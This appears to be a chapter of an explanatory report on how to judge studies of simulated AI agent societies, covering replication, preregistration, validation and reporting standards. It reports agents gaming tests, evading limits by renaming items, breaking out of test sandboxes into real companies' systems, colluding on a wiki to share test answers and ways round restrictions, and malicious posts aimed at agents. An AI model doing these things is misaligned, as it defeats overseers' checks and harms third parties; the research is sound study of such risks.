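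A few accounts under human influence can also look like a movement. In data from April and May 2026, Cha and Kim found that two accounts wrote 44% of the strong claims about AI agents as a group. They point out that unusual prompts could explain this, and they couldn't verify that every account was non-human.

The owner of the agent that founded Crustafarianism could clear up much of the uncertainty by publishing the agent's SOUL.md file, its memory and all the messages it received before the founding post. If the owner had asked for a religion, the post would show only that the model can write a funny one. If SOUL.md contained nothing about religion and the owner really was asleep, the agent's choice of topic would be much more interesting, though the lobster theme would still come partly from OpenClaw's branding.

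Some posts are risky whether a person or another agent wrote them, because an agent that obeys them can harm its owner. 10a Labs classed 3,378 posts, about 1.5% of its sample, as openly malicious, including attempts to steal passwords and to get agents to run harmful commands.

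## What does psychology's replication crisis teach about these studies?

In the early 2010s, psychologists began to find that they could not reproduce many of their field's published results. This became known as the replication crisis. Coached participants, as in the Stanford Prison Experiment, were only part of the problem. Honest researchers using accepted methods had also reached false conclusions, and people who study agent societies can do the same.

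### A song that made people younger

In *False-Positive Psychology*, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011) showed how easily this happens. They found statistical evidence that listening to a song makes people younger, which is impossible. Students listened to either the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" or an instrumental track, and then gave their dates of birth. When the researchers adjusted for the ages of the students' fathers, the students who had heard the Beatles were almost a year and a half younger than the others. The P value was 0.040, below the usual threshold of 0.05.

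All of this was true but incomplete, and Simmons and colleagues disclosed the rest in the same paper. They had tested 34 students but first reported only 20, because they dropped a third group that heard a children's song. They had asked 12 questions but mentioned only two. They had also checked the results after roughly every ten students, with no plan for when to stop. Without the adjustment for fathers' ages, the P value was 0.33.

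A false positive is a test result that indicates an effect where none exists. When there is no effect, one planned test at the usual threshold produces a false positive 5% of the time. Simmons and colleagues used 15,000 sets of random numbers to measure how much a few common freedoms in collecting and analyzing data raise that rate.

| What the researcher may do | False-positive rate |
|---|---|
| Pick from two related measures and their average | 9.5% |
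| Add 10 people per group if the first 20 show nothing | 7.7% |
| Choose whether and how to take gender into account | 11.7% |
| Drop one of three conditions, or keep them all | 12.6% |
| All of the above | 60.7% |

Simmons and colleagues argue that when several analyses are defensible, honest researchers easily persuade themselves that the one that gave the result they wanted was the right one all along.

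### Repeating the experiments

In *Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science* (2015), the Open Science Collaboration, a group of 270 researchers, repeated 100 studies from three psychology journals. They used the original materials where they could, asked the original authors to review the replication plans, and registered those plans publicly before starting.

Of the 100 original studies, 97 had reported a positive result. If all 97 effects had been real and accurately measured, about 89 of the repeats should have reached significance, but only 35 did. The average effect in the repeats was half the original size. More surprising results were less likely to replicate, though the correlation was fairly weak (−0.24). This is a reason to take extra care with surprising claims about AI agents, such as stories that they committed arson.

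A failed replication doesn't prove that the original result was false. The replication may have missed a real effect by chance, or a difference between the two experiments may have changed the result.

Newer evidence comes from SCORE, a large programme funded by the US defence research agency DARPA. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) covers 164 papers from 2009 to 2018, in fields from economics to education. About half (49.3%) replicated, and the median effect fell from a correlation of 0.25 to 0.10 in the replications. The share that replicated depends heavily on what counts as success, since 13 definitions gave figures from 28.6% to 74.8%.

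Effects shrink when studies are repeated, partly because journals prefer significant results. A small study can usually reach significance only if luck makes the effect look bigger than it is, so published studies include too many lucky ones. The same probably happens with simulated towns, so a town that becomes famous for its extreme behaviour is likely to look less extreme when someone runs it again.

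SCORE also asked people to predict which results would replicate. According to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026), the two groups of forecasters were right 76% and 78% of the time by their best measures. An informed reader's doubts about a striking result are therefore some evidence against it, but they can't replace repeating the study.

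### Twenty-nine answers to one question

Results can also vary when researchers analyze the same data. For *Many Analysts, One Data Set* (2018), Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues gave 29 teams the same football records and asked whether referees are more likely to show red cards to dark-skinned players than to light-skinned ones. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect and nine did not. Estimates of dark-skinned players' odds of a red card, relative to light-skinned players', ranged from 11% lower to almost three times as high, with a median of 31% higher. Neither the teams' expertise nor their prior beliefs explained much of the spread.

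The question was also ambiguous, because it could mean a simple difference in red cards or the difference that remains after allowing for things like a player's position, which require different analyses. "Which town was the safest?" is just as ambiguous in Emergence World, where the town with no crimes had the most confirmed deceptions.

Analysts often agree on the conclusion even when their numbers differ. In *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), another SCORE paper, at least five analysts reanalyzed the data from each of 100 studies. Only 34% of the reanalyses gave nearly the same effect size as the original, but 74% led to the same conclusion and 2% to the opposite one. A single published analysis is therefore better evidence of an effect's direction than of its size.

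### How many chances does a simulation team have?

Suppose that a team runs k independent tests of things that have no real effect. The chance of at least one false positive follows the same formula as the chance of finding a striking episode in a long log, with a probability of 5% per test:

1 − 0.95^k

This is 5% for one test, 23% for five and 51% for fourteen.

Suppose researchers want to know whether agents in Larkhill, the invented town, steal more when it rains. In this example, rain makes no difference. The researchers compare ten rainy runs with ten dry ones, counting each run as one observation. They have several choices to make before they publish.

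| Choice | Options | Total k | 1 − 0.95^k |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 3 models | 3 | 14% |
| Prompt | 3 wordings | 9 | 37% |
| Measure | Thefts, thieves, value stolen or threats | 36 | 84% |
| Length | 7, 10 or 15 days | 108 | 99.6% |
| Runs | All of them, or all but the odd-looking ones | 216 | Over 99.9% |

The last three rows overstate the risk, because those choices reuse the same runs. A town with many thefts by day 7 will usually have many by day 15 too, so tests on the two days tend to agree. In the simulations by Simmons and colleagues, three tests on related measures gave a false-positive rate of 9.5%, while the formula gives 14.3%.

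Because every combination of model and prompt needs fresh runs, a team with all these choices would find an effect of rain at least 37% of the time. It could stop at the first combination that showed an effect, without trying all 216, and honestly say that it had done only a few tests.

The table leaves out the option of adding runs until the result is significant. Simmons and colleagues simulated a researcher who starts with ten observations per group, then repeatedly adds one to each group and tests again, up to 50 per group. That researcher gets a false positive 22% of the time. In an agent simulation, adding another pair of towns may take a single command.

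### What is easier with agents, and what is harder

The Open Science Collaboration needed three years to select and complete its replications, partly because it had to recruit new participants. Repeating a simulated town study requires only the software, the model and money for computing. The software can also log every prompt and action, so outsiders can check far more than they could in most psychology experiments.

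Sharing data and code would make these studies easier to check. The Center for Open Science reports that data were available for only 24% of 600 papers that SCORE examined. When researchers shared both data and code, others could at least approximately reproduce 91% of the papers' results. When others had to rebuild the data from public sources, the figure was 38%.

Simulations are also easy to rerun, so researchers can try every reasonable combination of choices and publish all the results, which is called a multiverse study. *TOP 2025*, a set of guidelines on research transparency, lists multiverse studies among the ways to verify a finding. If rain increased theft in only 9 of Larkhill's 216 combinations, readers would see that the effect was doubtful.

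Simulations are easy to rerun, but the extra runs are also easy to hide. A psychologist who tries an experiment ten times needs ten groups of volunteers, and colleagues will probably notice. A simulation team could run ten simulated towns overnight and delete nine, and its paper would look the same as one based on a single run.

Pilot runs also let a team adjust the prompt until something exciting happens. This can be worse than an ordinary false positive because repeating the experiment won't expose it. The Beatles result came from chance, so it would probably disappear with new students. But if a line in the prompt about social dominance makes agents punch one another, they will do so again in an exact repeat.

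A statistically significant difference can also be too small to matter. Simulations are easy to repeat thousands of times, and with that many runs even a trivial difference between two models will pass the 0.05 threshold, so the size of the difference matters more than the P value.

Replication is also difficult because companies withdraw their models. Psychologists can nearly always find new people to test, but nobody outside the company can repeat an experiment on a model that is no longer available. If a newer model behaves differently, researchers can't tell whether the first result was a fluke or the models differ. Models with downloadable weights avoid this problem, as long as someone keeps a copy.

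### Preregistration and registered reports

Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2018) wished their earlier paper had recommended preregistration, which means specifying the conditions, measures and analyses before collecting any data. On their website, AsPredicted, researchers preregister a study by answering eight questions, including what their main hypothesis is, how they will measure the outcome, how many observations they will collect and which ones they will exclude. The site then produces a dated one-page document.

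In its plan for Larkhill, the team could name the exact model version and attach the prompt. It could commit to 20 rainy and 20 dry runs of 15 days each, with thefts per living agent per day as the only main measure, and to excluding a run only if the software crashed. The team could still count threats or stop at day 7, but readers would know that it had departed from the plan.

A registered report goes further by having a journal's reviewers judge the study's introduction and methods before the researchers collect data. If the journal accepts this plan, it commits to publishing the study whatever the result, provided the researchers follow the plan.

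| Problem | Preregistration | Registered report |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a measure after seeing the results | Exposes it, if readers check the plan | Exposes it, and reviewers have the plan |
| A journal rejecting a dull result | Doesn't prevent it | Prevents it |
| A loaded prompt | Doesn't prevent it | Reviewers may catch it before the first run |
| Hidden pilot runs before the plan | Doesn't prevent them | Doesn't prevent them |

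The second row concerns publication bias, the tendency to publish positive results more often than others. A 2021 comparison, *An Excess of Positive Results*, found that the data supported the first hypothesis in 96% of 152 ordinary psychology papers but in only 44% of 71 registered reports. Less bias in registered reports plausibly explains much of this gap. Researchers may also choose registered reports for ideas they are less sure about, which would widen the gap without any bias.

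Companies that announce results on their own blogs don't need a journal's approval, so registered reports would do little to change their incentives. A public preregistration would at least let outsiders ask what happened to any unpublished runs.

### Who preregisters experiments on AI agents?

There seems to be no published count of how many agent-society studies are preregistered. *The PIMMUR Principles* doesn't include preregistration among its six criteria, although its auditors preregistered their own work. The subject is now getting attention in papers such as *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026).

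Preregistration can make a study's criteria trustworthy, but it can't fix a flawed design. *Animarium* (2026), a report on a simulation platform, describes a study of Montelago, a fictional Italian municipality of 120 AI personas with low, medium or high trust. The researchers preregistered seven criteria for deciding whether the agents would reliably show the level of trust assigned to them. The agents did, although the differences between levels were smaller than intended. However, each prompt contained both a direct label, such as "critical distruster", and a story that conveyed the same attitude, so the researchers couldn't tell which had produced the result. It took a later experiment to separate the two.

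*Explore or Confirm?* (2026), which tests how AI agents choose scientific measurements, is a better model of record-keeping, although its agents don't form a society. The researchers registered and dated each later change before collecting the data it affected. They also disclosed that, before the main run, they dropped a planned limit on how often an agent could order the same measurement again, because agents in trial runs had got round it by inventing new names for items.

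Statisticians who run simulations have faced the same temptations, even without AI agents. *Pitfalls and potentials in simulation studies* (2022) warns that undisclosed changes to a simulation can make almost any statistical method look better than competing methods, and recommends preregistering protocols.

Hidden pilot runs remain the hardest problem. The title of *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) points to an attractive solution, registering a study for a model that hasn't been released yet. An outside team can't have tuned its prompt on a model it has never been able to use. This would reduce the problem without removing it, because a company testing its own model could have tuned the prompt before registering the study, and a prompt tuned on the previous model may still work on the next one.

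### Is preregistration worth the trouble?

Preregistration does nothing for theory, as some critics point out. A team can preregister a pointless question or a badly designed town, and Montelago shows that even a careful plan can contain a confound. But that isn't much of a reason to skip preregistration, because even a good theory of why agents steal needs tests that could count against it, and a test is much weaker if the team can switch measures after seeing the result.

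A more practical worry is that plans are often vague or researchers ignore them. A plan that reads "We will examine antisocial behaviour" would allow almost any analysis. Simmons and colleagues found a similar problem when they checked how psychologists had used their 2011 advice. In only four of the 23 articles that cited their disclosure rules did researchers cite them to say they had disclosed everything required. The most common type of citation mentioned only the least important rule, a minimum of 20 participants per group.

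The most embarrassing case involved reformers themselves. In 2023, Protzko and colleagues reported in Nature Human Behaviour that four laboratories had replicated one another's new findings 86% of the time, and credited practices such as preregistration and large samples for the high rate. The team included Leif Nelson, an author of the 2011 paper, and Brian Nosek, a leader of the 2015 replication project. Bak-Coleman and Devezer objected to how the team calculated the rate. As the Amsterdam psychology magazine Spiegeloog explains, the team had counted significant results across all the repeats instead of how many of the 16 effects had replicated. A stricter measure in the paper's supplement gave 71%.

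The journal retracted the paper in September 2024. According to the retraction notice, the team had not preregistered the analyses behind the main claim, despite stating in the article that it had, and had chosen measures and analyses with knowledge of the data. So the word "preregistered" in a paper proves very little until someone compares the paper with the plan. Public plans are useful because they allow this comparison. Without them, critics of this paper could only have suspected a problem.

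The last common objection is that science needs exploration, and that nobody could have planned to look for an agent voting for its own removal. Simmons and colleagues agree that researchers should explore, and ask only that they label exploratory results as such or repeat the same design and analysis on new data. Repeating a study is much easier with agents than with people. A team could explore ten towns freely, write down the most interesting pattern, and then check for it in twenty new ones.

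A claim that a behavior can occur may not need preregistration, so the lack of it is no reason to dismiss a well-documented case of an agent deceiving its operators.

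## What do the results say about people, or about AI systems in use?

Even a preregistered result from many runs describes only simulated agents. It applies to people only if the agents behave as people do, and to a company's AI agents only if the simulated town resembles the company in the ways that affect the result.

### How often do researchers check against real people?

Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation*, reviewed 35 studies in which interacting LLM agents were meant to reproduce human social behaviour. They looked at how researchers had validated each model, meaning how they checked that it represents what it is supposed to. Fifteen studies relied entirely on subjective judgement, such as raters deciding whether a conversation seemed believable or researchers noting that a result resembled a familiar social pattern.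 Another seven relied mainly on such judgements. About half of the 35 included some objective comparison with evidence from outside the model, such as posts by real Twitter users.

A comparison with real data can still test the wrong behavior. If researchers want to know how a feed algorithm changes what users share, they need to show that the agents share posts as real users do, and it hardly helps to show that they write like real users. Larooij and Törnberg found this kind of mismatch between test and research question in several studies. They also found that objective comparisons often reveal differences that believability tests miss. Models tend to write longer and politer messages than people, and in one simulation of Reddit, the agents followed early likes and dislikes more than people do.

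Most of the studies used a single run, which Larooij and Törnberg link to the cost of computing. But they also estimate that a run with 100 agents and a cheap model cost about $5 in mid-2025, so 30 runs would have cost about $150. At that price, cost is a better reason for not testing hundreds of settings than for not doing a second run.

The much larger audit in *The PIMMUR Principles* found that 36.1% of studies met its Realism criterion by comparing their results with data about real people. The share was 69.0% for studies of misinformation but 17.6% for studies of conformity. None of the few open-ended agent societies met the criterion. Emergence World's crime figures seem to have no suitable human comparison, because its agents are given a command for arson and residents of real towns are not. A study can also meet the criterion without showing that its agents resemble people, because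 it only has to make the comparison, whatever the result.

### A social network without people

The reviewers' own work is a good test of what such a simulation can show. In *Can We Fix Social Media?*, Larooij and Törnberg (2025) built a social network with 500 AI users to see whether changes to the platform would make it less polarised. They took each user's age, party, religion and other traits from a large survey of American voters, and a language model added a job and hobbies. At each step, a randomly chosen user could write a post about a news story, repost something or follow someone. They ran the simulation five times with GPT-4o mini, for 10,000 steps each time. Two other models produced the same general patterns.

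To measure how far users kept to their own party, Larooij and Törnberg used the E–I index:

E–I = (E − I) / (E + I)

The E-I index is (E − I)/(E + I), where E is the number of follows between different political groups and I is the number within a group. It is −1 if everyone follows only their own side. It averaged −0.84, which means that about 92% of follows stayed within a group. The top 10% of users received 75–80% of all follows. Users who were more partisan had slightly more followers, but the correlation was only 0.11, so partisanship accounted for about 1% of the variation in follower numbers (0.11² ≈ 0.012).

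The platform's feed promoted popular posts, which is a simple form of recommendation algorithm. Yet Larooij and Törnberg conclude that these problems can arise without recommendation algorithms, and Gizmodo's *Researchers Made a Social Media Platform Where Every User Was AI* reported that the platform had "no algorithms" recommending posts. According to the paper, each user saw ten posts at a time, five from accounts they followed and five widely reposted ones from strangers. The researchers themselves call the second group a proxy for algorithmic amplification.

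One of the six changes they tested comes closer to a network without an algorithm, because it chose the strangers' posts by date instead of popularity. In the table, the Gini coefficient measures inequality, from 0 if everyone has the same amount to 1 if one user has everything.

| | Popularity feed | Chronological feed |
|---|---|---|
| Followers of the most-followed user | 203 | 56 |
| Gini coefficient for followers | 0.83 | 0.51 |
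| Gini coefficient for reposts | 0.94 | 0.73 |
| Tendency to follow one's own side | Strong | No weaker |
| Link between partisanship and influence | Weak | Stronger |

Users had 6.9 followers on average with either feed, so the chronological feed spread attention more evenly without reducing it. The headline finding is right about the echo chambers, which formed even without the popularity ranking, but wrong about the concentration of attention, much of which came from the algorithm.

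The echo chambers are still weak evidence about people. Every agent's persona included a political identity, and a model told to play a Republican may follow other Republicans because that fits the stereotype. Larooij and Törnberg's review cites research in which models exaggerated stereotypes when impersonating social groups. Hiding users' biographies made little difference, but posts can also reveal someone's politics. A more direct test would show real people the same profiles and posts and compare their choices of whom to follow with the agents' choices. The researchers instead compared their network with well-known patterns on social media. Their review classes this method as subjective and warns about it because the model's training data may describe those patterns.

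The experiment shows that following and reposting along party lines can be enough to produce echo chambers, if users behave like these agents. Other causes could produce the same pattern, so it doesn't show that real echo chambers arose this way. The experiment also had no recommendation algorithm, but Gizmodo points out that the models learned from people whose online behaviour algorithms had already shaped.

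The results for the other five changes need similar caution. Larooij and Törnberg treat the effects as upper limits on what a real platform could achieve, because they made each change more extreme than a company would. That holds only if real users respond no more strongly than the agents did. Promoting posts that showed empathy or reasoning increased cross-party following the most, moving the average E–I index from −0.84 to −0.74. One of the five runs without any change also scored −0.74, so even this effect is uncertain.

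Scientific American's *Algorithms really do create political polarization* describes an experiment on real users, in which a browser extension reordered their X feeds and reduced the feeds' polarising effect. This is compatible with the simulation's findings, because the simulation measured who followed whom, while the experiment measured how feeds affected their readers. But it would be wrong to conclude from the simulation that algorithms hardly matter. Larooij and Törnberg call their findings a starting point for further inquiry.

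### Which questions suit the method?

In their review of the field, Larooij and Törnberg write that simulations of AI agent societies lack both the simplicity of a theoretical model and the support of real data, and so appear to contribute neither theory nor findings. They see more promise in using the simulations to explore ideas at an early stage. Yet in the social network paper, which they posted while a journal was still considering the review, they describe their experiment as one of the first to use the method to contribute to social theory.

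Others are more hopeful. Ye and colleagues cite a 2025 position paper by Anthis, Liu and colleagues whose title calls LLM social simulations "a promising research method". Social media companies increasingly restrict researchers' access, and a simulation lets researchers try changes that no company would allow. *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026) adds that browser-extension studies need technical skills, money and consenting users. It therefore uses simulated users to compare several changes before any test on people.

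Using a simulation to choose which changes to test on people is sensible, because the later test would show if a change worked only on agents. But if researchers drop a change because it failed in the simulation, the test won't show whether it would have helped people. Researchers could look for such mistakes by including one or two of the dropped changes in the human test.

In *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary*, Wu, Peng and colleagues (2026) propose limiting what researchers may claim. They worry mainly that a model tends to act as an "average persona", giving typical answers and too few unusual ones. In a game where players chose a number, GPT-4 favoured the same numbers as people did (33, 50 and 66) but picked other numbers much less often. Wu and colleagues reviewed 21 studies, most of which compared their agents with real data. Fewer than half checked whether the agents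 varied as much as people, and most of those that did found less variety.

A model of crowds by the sociologist Mark Granovetter shows why variety matters. Suppose that each of 100 people will join a protest once a certain number of others have joined. If those numbers run from 0 to 99, the person with 0 starts, the person with 1 follows, and eventually all 100 join. If instead half of the people need 49 others and half need 50, the average is still 49.5, but nobody starts. A simulation could therefore match the average person perfectly and still be completely wrong about how many people join.

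Wu and colleagues advise that when agents vary too little, researchers should claim only broad patterns in the group as a whole. The echo-chamber experiment by Ye and colleagues supports a claim of that kind. An echo chamber appeared whether supporters or opponents of AI regulation held the best-connected positions, with 76% of interactions staying within a group in the first case and 69% in the second. Anyone applying those percentages to a real network would need to know who its best-connected users are.

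In Granovetter's example, the lack of variety changes even the broad pattern, so the rule works best for patterns that don't depend on variety. Wu and colleagues give the example of Thomas Schelling's housing model, in which neighbourhoods become segregated even though all the residents follow the same simple rule.

Ye and colleagues are somewhat more permissive. They argue that a claim deserves extra weight if it holds up when the wording, design and model change, although the evidence for it is still weaker than evidence from people. That seems right, but different companies train their models on similar text, so the models may agree because they share the same errors about how people behave.

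### From a simulated town to a company's agents

For a claim about AI, one well-documented case is enough to show that a model is capable of an act, but it says little about how often the model does it. If an act occurs in the only run, we can be 95% confident merely that it happens in at least 5% of such runs. A clean record in one run is equally uninformative. If none of n runs contains the act, the true share of runs that would contain it could still be as high as this, at the same level of confidence:

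1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The limit is 95% for one run, 9.5% for 30 and 1% for 300. The Claude town's lack of crime is therefore as weak a guide to how often crime occurs as a single fire is to how often fires occur. Both calculations hold only if nobody chose the run for its result. They apply only to more runs of the same town, and a company's office differs from that town in several ways.

| | Emergence World | A company's agents | Possible effect |
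|---|---|---|---|
| Stakes | Credits and buildings are database entries | Money, data and customers are real | Agents may be more reckless when nothing is real |
| Framing | Agents play characters with rivals and personalities | Agents receive tasks | Role-play may invite drama |
| Models | Cheaper versions | Often stronger ones | Stronger models may obey rules better, or be better at getting round them |
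| Operator | Nobody assigns work or corrects mistakes | Staff give instructions and can stop an agent | Supervision may prevent harm, if someone is watching |

Most of these differences suggest that the town exaggerates the danger, but events in the summer of 2026 are a reason to be careful about dismissing the results.

In July, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had got out of a test environment and broken into another company's systems. Days later, Anthropic said that some of its Claude models had hacked into three companies during cybersecurity tests, as Foo reported for Reuters in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. In early August, Cai reported further cases for Reuters in *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents implicated in new security breaches*.

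Michigan Public's *Why did OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models hack other companies?* (2026) says the first two incidents were not equally serious and attributes Anthropic's to human error. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that a contractor had given the models internet access because of a "misunderstanding", and that neither Anthropic nor the affected companies noticed the breaches until the week of the announcement. Insurance Journal (2026) repeats a Reuters report that OpenAI learned what its agent had done only after the victim, the AI company Hugging Face, had contained the attack. OpenAI says the report contains inaccuracies but hasn't identified them.

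Both companies were only testing their agents, but the agents broke into real systems. An agent's behaviour in an artificial task can therefore matter outside it. The operators also provided less protection than the table suggests, because they apparently weren't watching.

### Did the simulations give useful warning?

In a blog post that Emergence AI published two months before these disclosures, Akkil and colleagues warned that monitoring agents and stepping in might be too slow. Their logs also showed agents breaking written rules. Both points seem to anticipate the disclosures, though "agents may break rules" is so general that almost any incident would confirm it. Nothing in the simulated towns indicated that the trouble would come from cybersecurity tests or that a contractor's mistake would contribute to it.

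Using the towns to rank companies by safety would have been misleading. The Claude and GPT-5-mini towns had the fewest crimes, yet Anthropic and OpenAI were the companies that disclosed break-ins. This isn't a fair test of the ranking, because the tasks were different and other companies may have missed incidents or kept them quiet. But it does show that a peaceful town is weak evidence of how an agent will behave in another setting.

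Research on agent societies should be most useful for predicting what agents do together. In September, for example, The Star's *EU probing OpenAI agents' takeover of German site* (2026) reported that thousands of OpenAI agents had defied their instructions and left about 18,000 messages on a German wiki for programmers, where they swapped answers to test questions and tips for getting round restrictions. A simulation that gave agents a difficult test and a shared noticeboard might have revealed this tendency in advance. Researchers could still build one and, in some runs, remove the noticeboard or change the reward for correct answers to find out what makes agents collude.

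To show that simulations give useful warning, researchers would need to publish dated predictions before companies deploy the agents. Each prediction would have to name the model, the task, the behaviour and a deadline. For example, a team could simulate 50 planned deployments and record what happens over the following year.

| | Serious rule-breaking | No serious rule-breaking |
|---|---|---|
| The team predicted trouble | 8 | 12 |
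| The team predicted no trouble | 2 | 28 |

These invented predictions would be useful despite the 12 false alarms, because trouble occurred in 40% of the deployments with a warning and only about 7% of those without one. A team that predicted trouble everywhere would have caught all ten bad cases, but the companies couldn't have used its predictions to tell which deployments were at greater risk. The team should also compare its predictions with those from a simpler test of a single agent. If that test picks out the same deployments, simulating a society hasn't improved the predictions.

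Nobody seems to have published a record like this for agent societies. One obstacle is that the record would depend on companies noticing when their agents misbehave. If Anthropic's three breaches had gone unnoticed, a prediction of trouble would have been recorded as a false alarm.

### The cost of ignoring a warning

Companies have to decide what to do before such a record exists. If a precaution costs C and would prevent a loss of L, it is worth taking when the probability of the loss, p, is high enough:

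p > C / L

Suppose cutting off internet access during a test costs a company $20,000 in delays, and a break-in would cost it $4 million. The precaution pays for itself if the chance of a break-in is above 0.5%. Giving up agents might cost $2 million, which would make sense only if the chance were above 50%. A striking result from one simulated town can't justify giving up agents, but it may be a good enough reason to cut off internet access during the test, especially if the company has no better evidence.

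The losses can go beyond the cost of repairing the damage. In August, The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that 15 state attorneys general had told OpenAI that it may have broken the law, and that the company was delaying the release of its Astra model. A company that dismisses every simulated crime as role-play avoids some false alarms, but it may skip a $20,000 precaution against such a loss.

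## What must a credible study contain?

Researchers can prevent most of the problems described so far, and in 2026 they proposed detailed standards for doing so. Among them, TRAILS sets out what researchers should change when testing whether a result holds up, and ODD+LLM complements it with a template for describing a simulation precisely enough that someone else can rebuild it.

### TRAILS and its audit card

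Ye and colleagues introduced TRAILS ("Taxonomy for Robustness Audits In LLM Simulations") in their May paper. They distinguish design changes, which alter the simulated system at the level of the agent, the interaction or the whole system, from wording changes, which alter only how the software presents that system to the model.

| Kind of change | What researchers can vary | Example from a simulated town |
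|---|---|---|
| Design: agent | Model, role, goals, reasoning, memory | Give the conflict mediator's role to a different model |
| Design: interaction | Who acts when, what others see, any intervention | Hide thefts from bystanders |
| Design: system | Environment, size and mix of the population | Double the number of residents |
| Wording | Format, order, labels, presentation of past events | Rename the arson command |

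Nobody can test everything on this list, so Ye and colleagues suggest starting with changes that could plausibly affect the claimed cause, and trying more than two versions of each. Researchers should also test several model families before claiming anything about LLM agents in general.

The team's audit card turns the list into a procedure with five steps:

1. State the claim and what must stay the same for it to survive, such as the direction of an effect.
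2. Label each planned change as design or wording, and as relevant or irrelevant. A relevant change has a counterpart in the real situation.
3. Register the changes, the number of runs and the criterion for survival before seeing any results.
4. Report the size and uncertainty of each effect.
5. Give the claim a verdict.

There are four possible verdicts:

- **Robust:** the claim survives every change tested, and the tests were broad and precise enough.
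- **Scope-limited:** it holds only under some of the relevant conditions.
- **Implementation-sensitive:** an irrelevant choice, such as the layout of a persona, substantially changes the conclusion.
- **Inconclusive:** the tests were too few or too imprecise to tell.

In October, Ye and colleagues applied the card to their own experiments with GPT-5.2. They classified the claim that its agents cooperate stably as implementation-sensitive, because bullet points were enough to end the cooperation. They classified the claim that agents form an echo chamber as inconclusive, despite 30 runs per condition. They had never specified how strongly agents must favour their own side to count as an echo chamber, so no amount of data could settle the question.

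The second step is open to dispute. Ye and colleagues label the frequency of agents' activity as irrelevant to the echo-chamber claim, and changing it affected the results with all four models. But real people also differ in how often they post, so someone could argue that activity is relevant and that the same data only limit the claim's scope. The labels therefore belong in the registered plan, so that nobody can change them later to rescue a claim.

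Ye and colleagues designed TRAILS for simulations of people, so a claim about AI needs a different test of relevance. Researchers should ask whether a design choice varies among the systems that companies use, as prompt layout does. TRAILS also doesn't cover the coding of behaviour, so a study that counts lies needs separate checks on whoever classifies statements as lies.

### ODD+LLM

Outsiders can't audit a simulation that they can't rebuild. Since 2006, modellers have used the ODD protocol ("Overview, Design concepts, Details") to describe classical simulations, in which equations or rules determine what agents do. Downes, Milletich and Hirst (2026), in *ODD+LLM*, add five blocks for agents that run on language models:

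| Block | What researchers must specify |
|---|---|
| A. Architecture | What agents remember, how the software retrieves it, which actions they can take |
| B. Identity | Where the personas come from and their exact text |
| C. Models | Version and settings of every model, including any judge |
| D. Behaviour | What goes into each call to a model, how the software words it, how it turns the answer into an action |
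| E. Validation | Number of runs, variation between them, comparisons, tests of wording |

Block D, the core of the template, covers details that papers rarely mention, such as what the software does when a call fails or an answer is unreadable. In Emergence World, whenever a call to the LLM judge failed, the software recorded all 50 actions in that batch as innocent. Akkil and colleagues report that this happened four times each in the Claude and Grok towns, so the judge never assessed up to 200 actions in each.

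The Emergence World preprint would already fill in much of the template, since it includes the prompt, the roles and the model names. But it gives the models' temperature, which controls how random their word choices are, only as each vendor's default, and it omits how many recent conversations the software adds to a prompt. Anyone rebuilding the town from the preprint would have to guess both values.

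To show that such details matter, Downes and colleagues rebuilt the naming game, in which pairs of agents try to choose the same letter. They used a newer model than the original study and only two letters, M and Q, and ran each version 20 times. In their main version, 7 of the 20 groups settled on M. In six other versions, each based on a reasonable reading of the original paper, between 6 and 11 groups settled on M, which is within the range of chance.

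The seventh alternative changed an easily missed instruction in the original paper. In the original, the model predicts a player's choice as an outside observer. When Downes and colleagues addressed the model as the player instead, all 20 groups settled on M, and did so three times as fast.

This is good evidence that overlooking one line can change a result. It is weaker evidence for the template because, as Downes and colleagues acknowledge, nobody has yet tested whether it helps readers rebuild a simulation more accurately. The other six versions suggest that many details make little difference, although 20 runs per version could easily miss a moderate effect.

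Downes and colleagues also reviewed 28 published simulations and found that none fully described its main call to a model. They report that details of how the software builds prompts and reads answers were "undetermined in 77% of cases", but their item scores show that this figure combines details that were missing (43%) with details that were only partly described (34%). One person did all the scoring, so these percentages are rough.

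### Does a cheating teammate make agents cheat?

The Emergence World claim that most needs a better study is that mixing models makes safe agents commit crimes. It rests on one mixed town. The idea is worth testing because *Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits* (2026) reports that agents with default prompts drifted towards antisocial behaviour over repeated social-dilemma games.

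*Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty, 2026) carefully tested a small-scale version of the question. The researchers gave coding tasks to 420 teams of three agents. Each task included a faulty test that honest code could not pass. A fourth teammate, scripted by the researchers, either said it had cheated and that "everyone does it", said it had reported the fault, or stayed silent. All three agents in a team used the same model, one of seven in the study.

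Ozer and colleagues registered five hypotheses before collecting any data, and reported that two failed. They also disclosed that they moved the notification earlier after their pilot, because the fastest models had finished before noticing the teammate's message. Software detected the cheating, and the judges who coded the agents' written justifications didn't know which model or condition a text came from.

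| Model | Cheated, silent teammate | Cheated, honest teammate | Cheated, cheating teammate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 78.3% | 45.0% | 98.3% |
| Two Claude models | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| All seven models | 62.9% | 55.7% | 66.2% |

The GPT agents never opened the message, so their results can't show how they respond to peers. Across all models, the evidence for the cheating teammate's influence is weaker than its P value of 0.004 suggests, because the test appears to treat teammates as independent. Ozer and colleagues also calculated a confidence interval by resampling whole teams. The odds of cheating with a cheating teammate were between 1.08 and 4.46 times the odds with a silent one, an interval that barely excludes no effect. The evidence for the honest teammate's influence is stronger, with an interval of 0.17 to 0.60.

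More than 90% of the Claude agents read the teammate's message, and most of those with a cheating teammate reported it to the user. This counts against the idea that Claude agents readily pick up bad habits. It doesn't settle what happened in Emergence World, because one message about a coding test is a much milder provocation than a neighbour repeatedly burning down an agent's home. None of the 40 Claude teams with a cheating teammate cheated, but the true rate of cheating in such teams could still be as high as 7%.

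### Testing the claim in a simulated town

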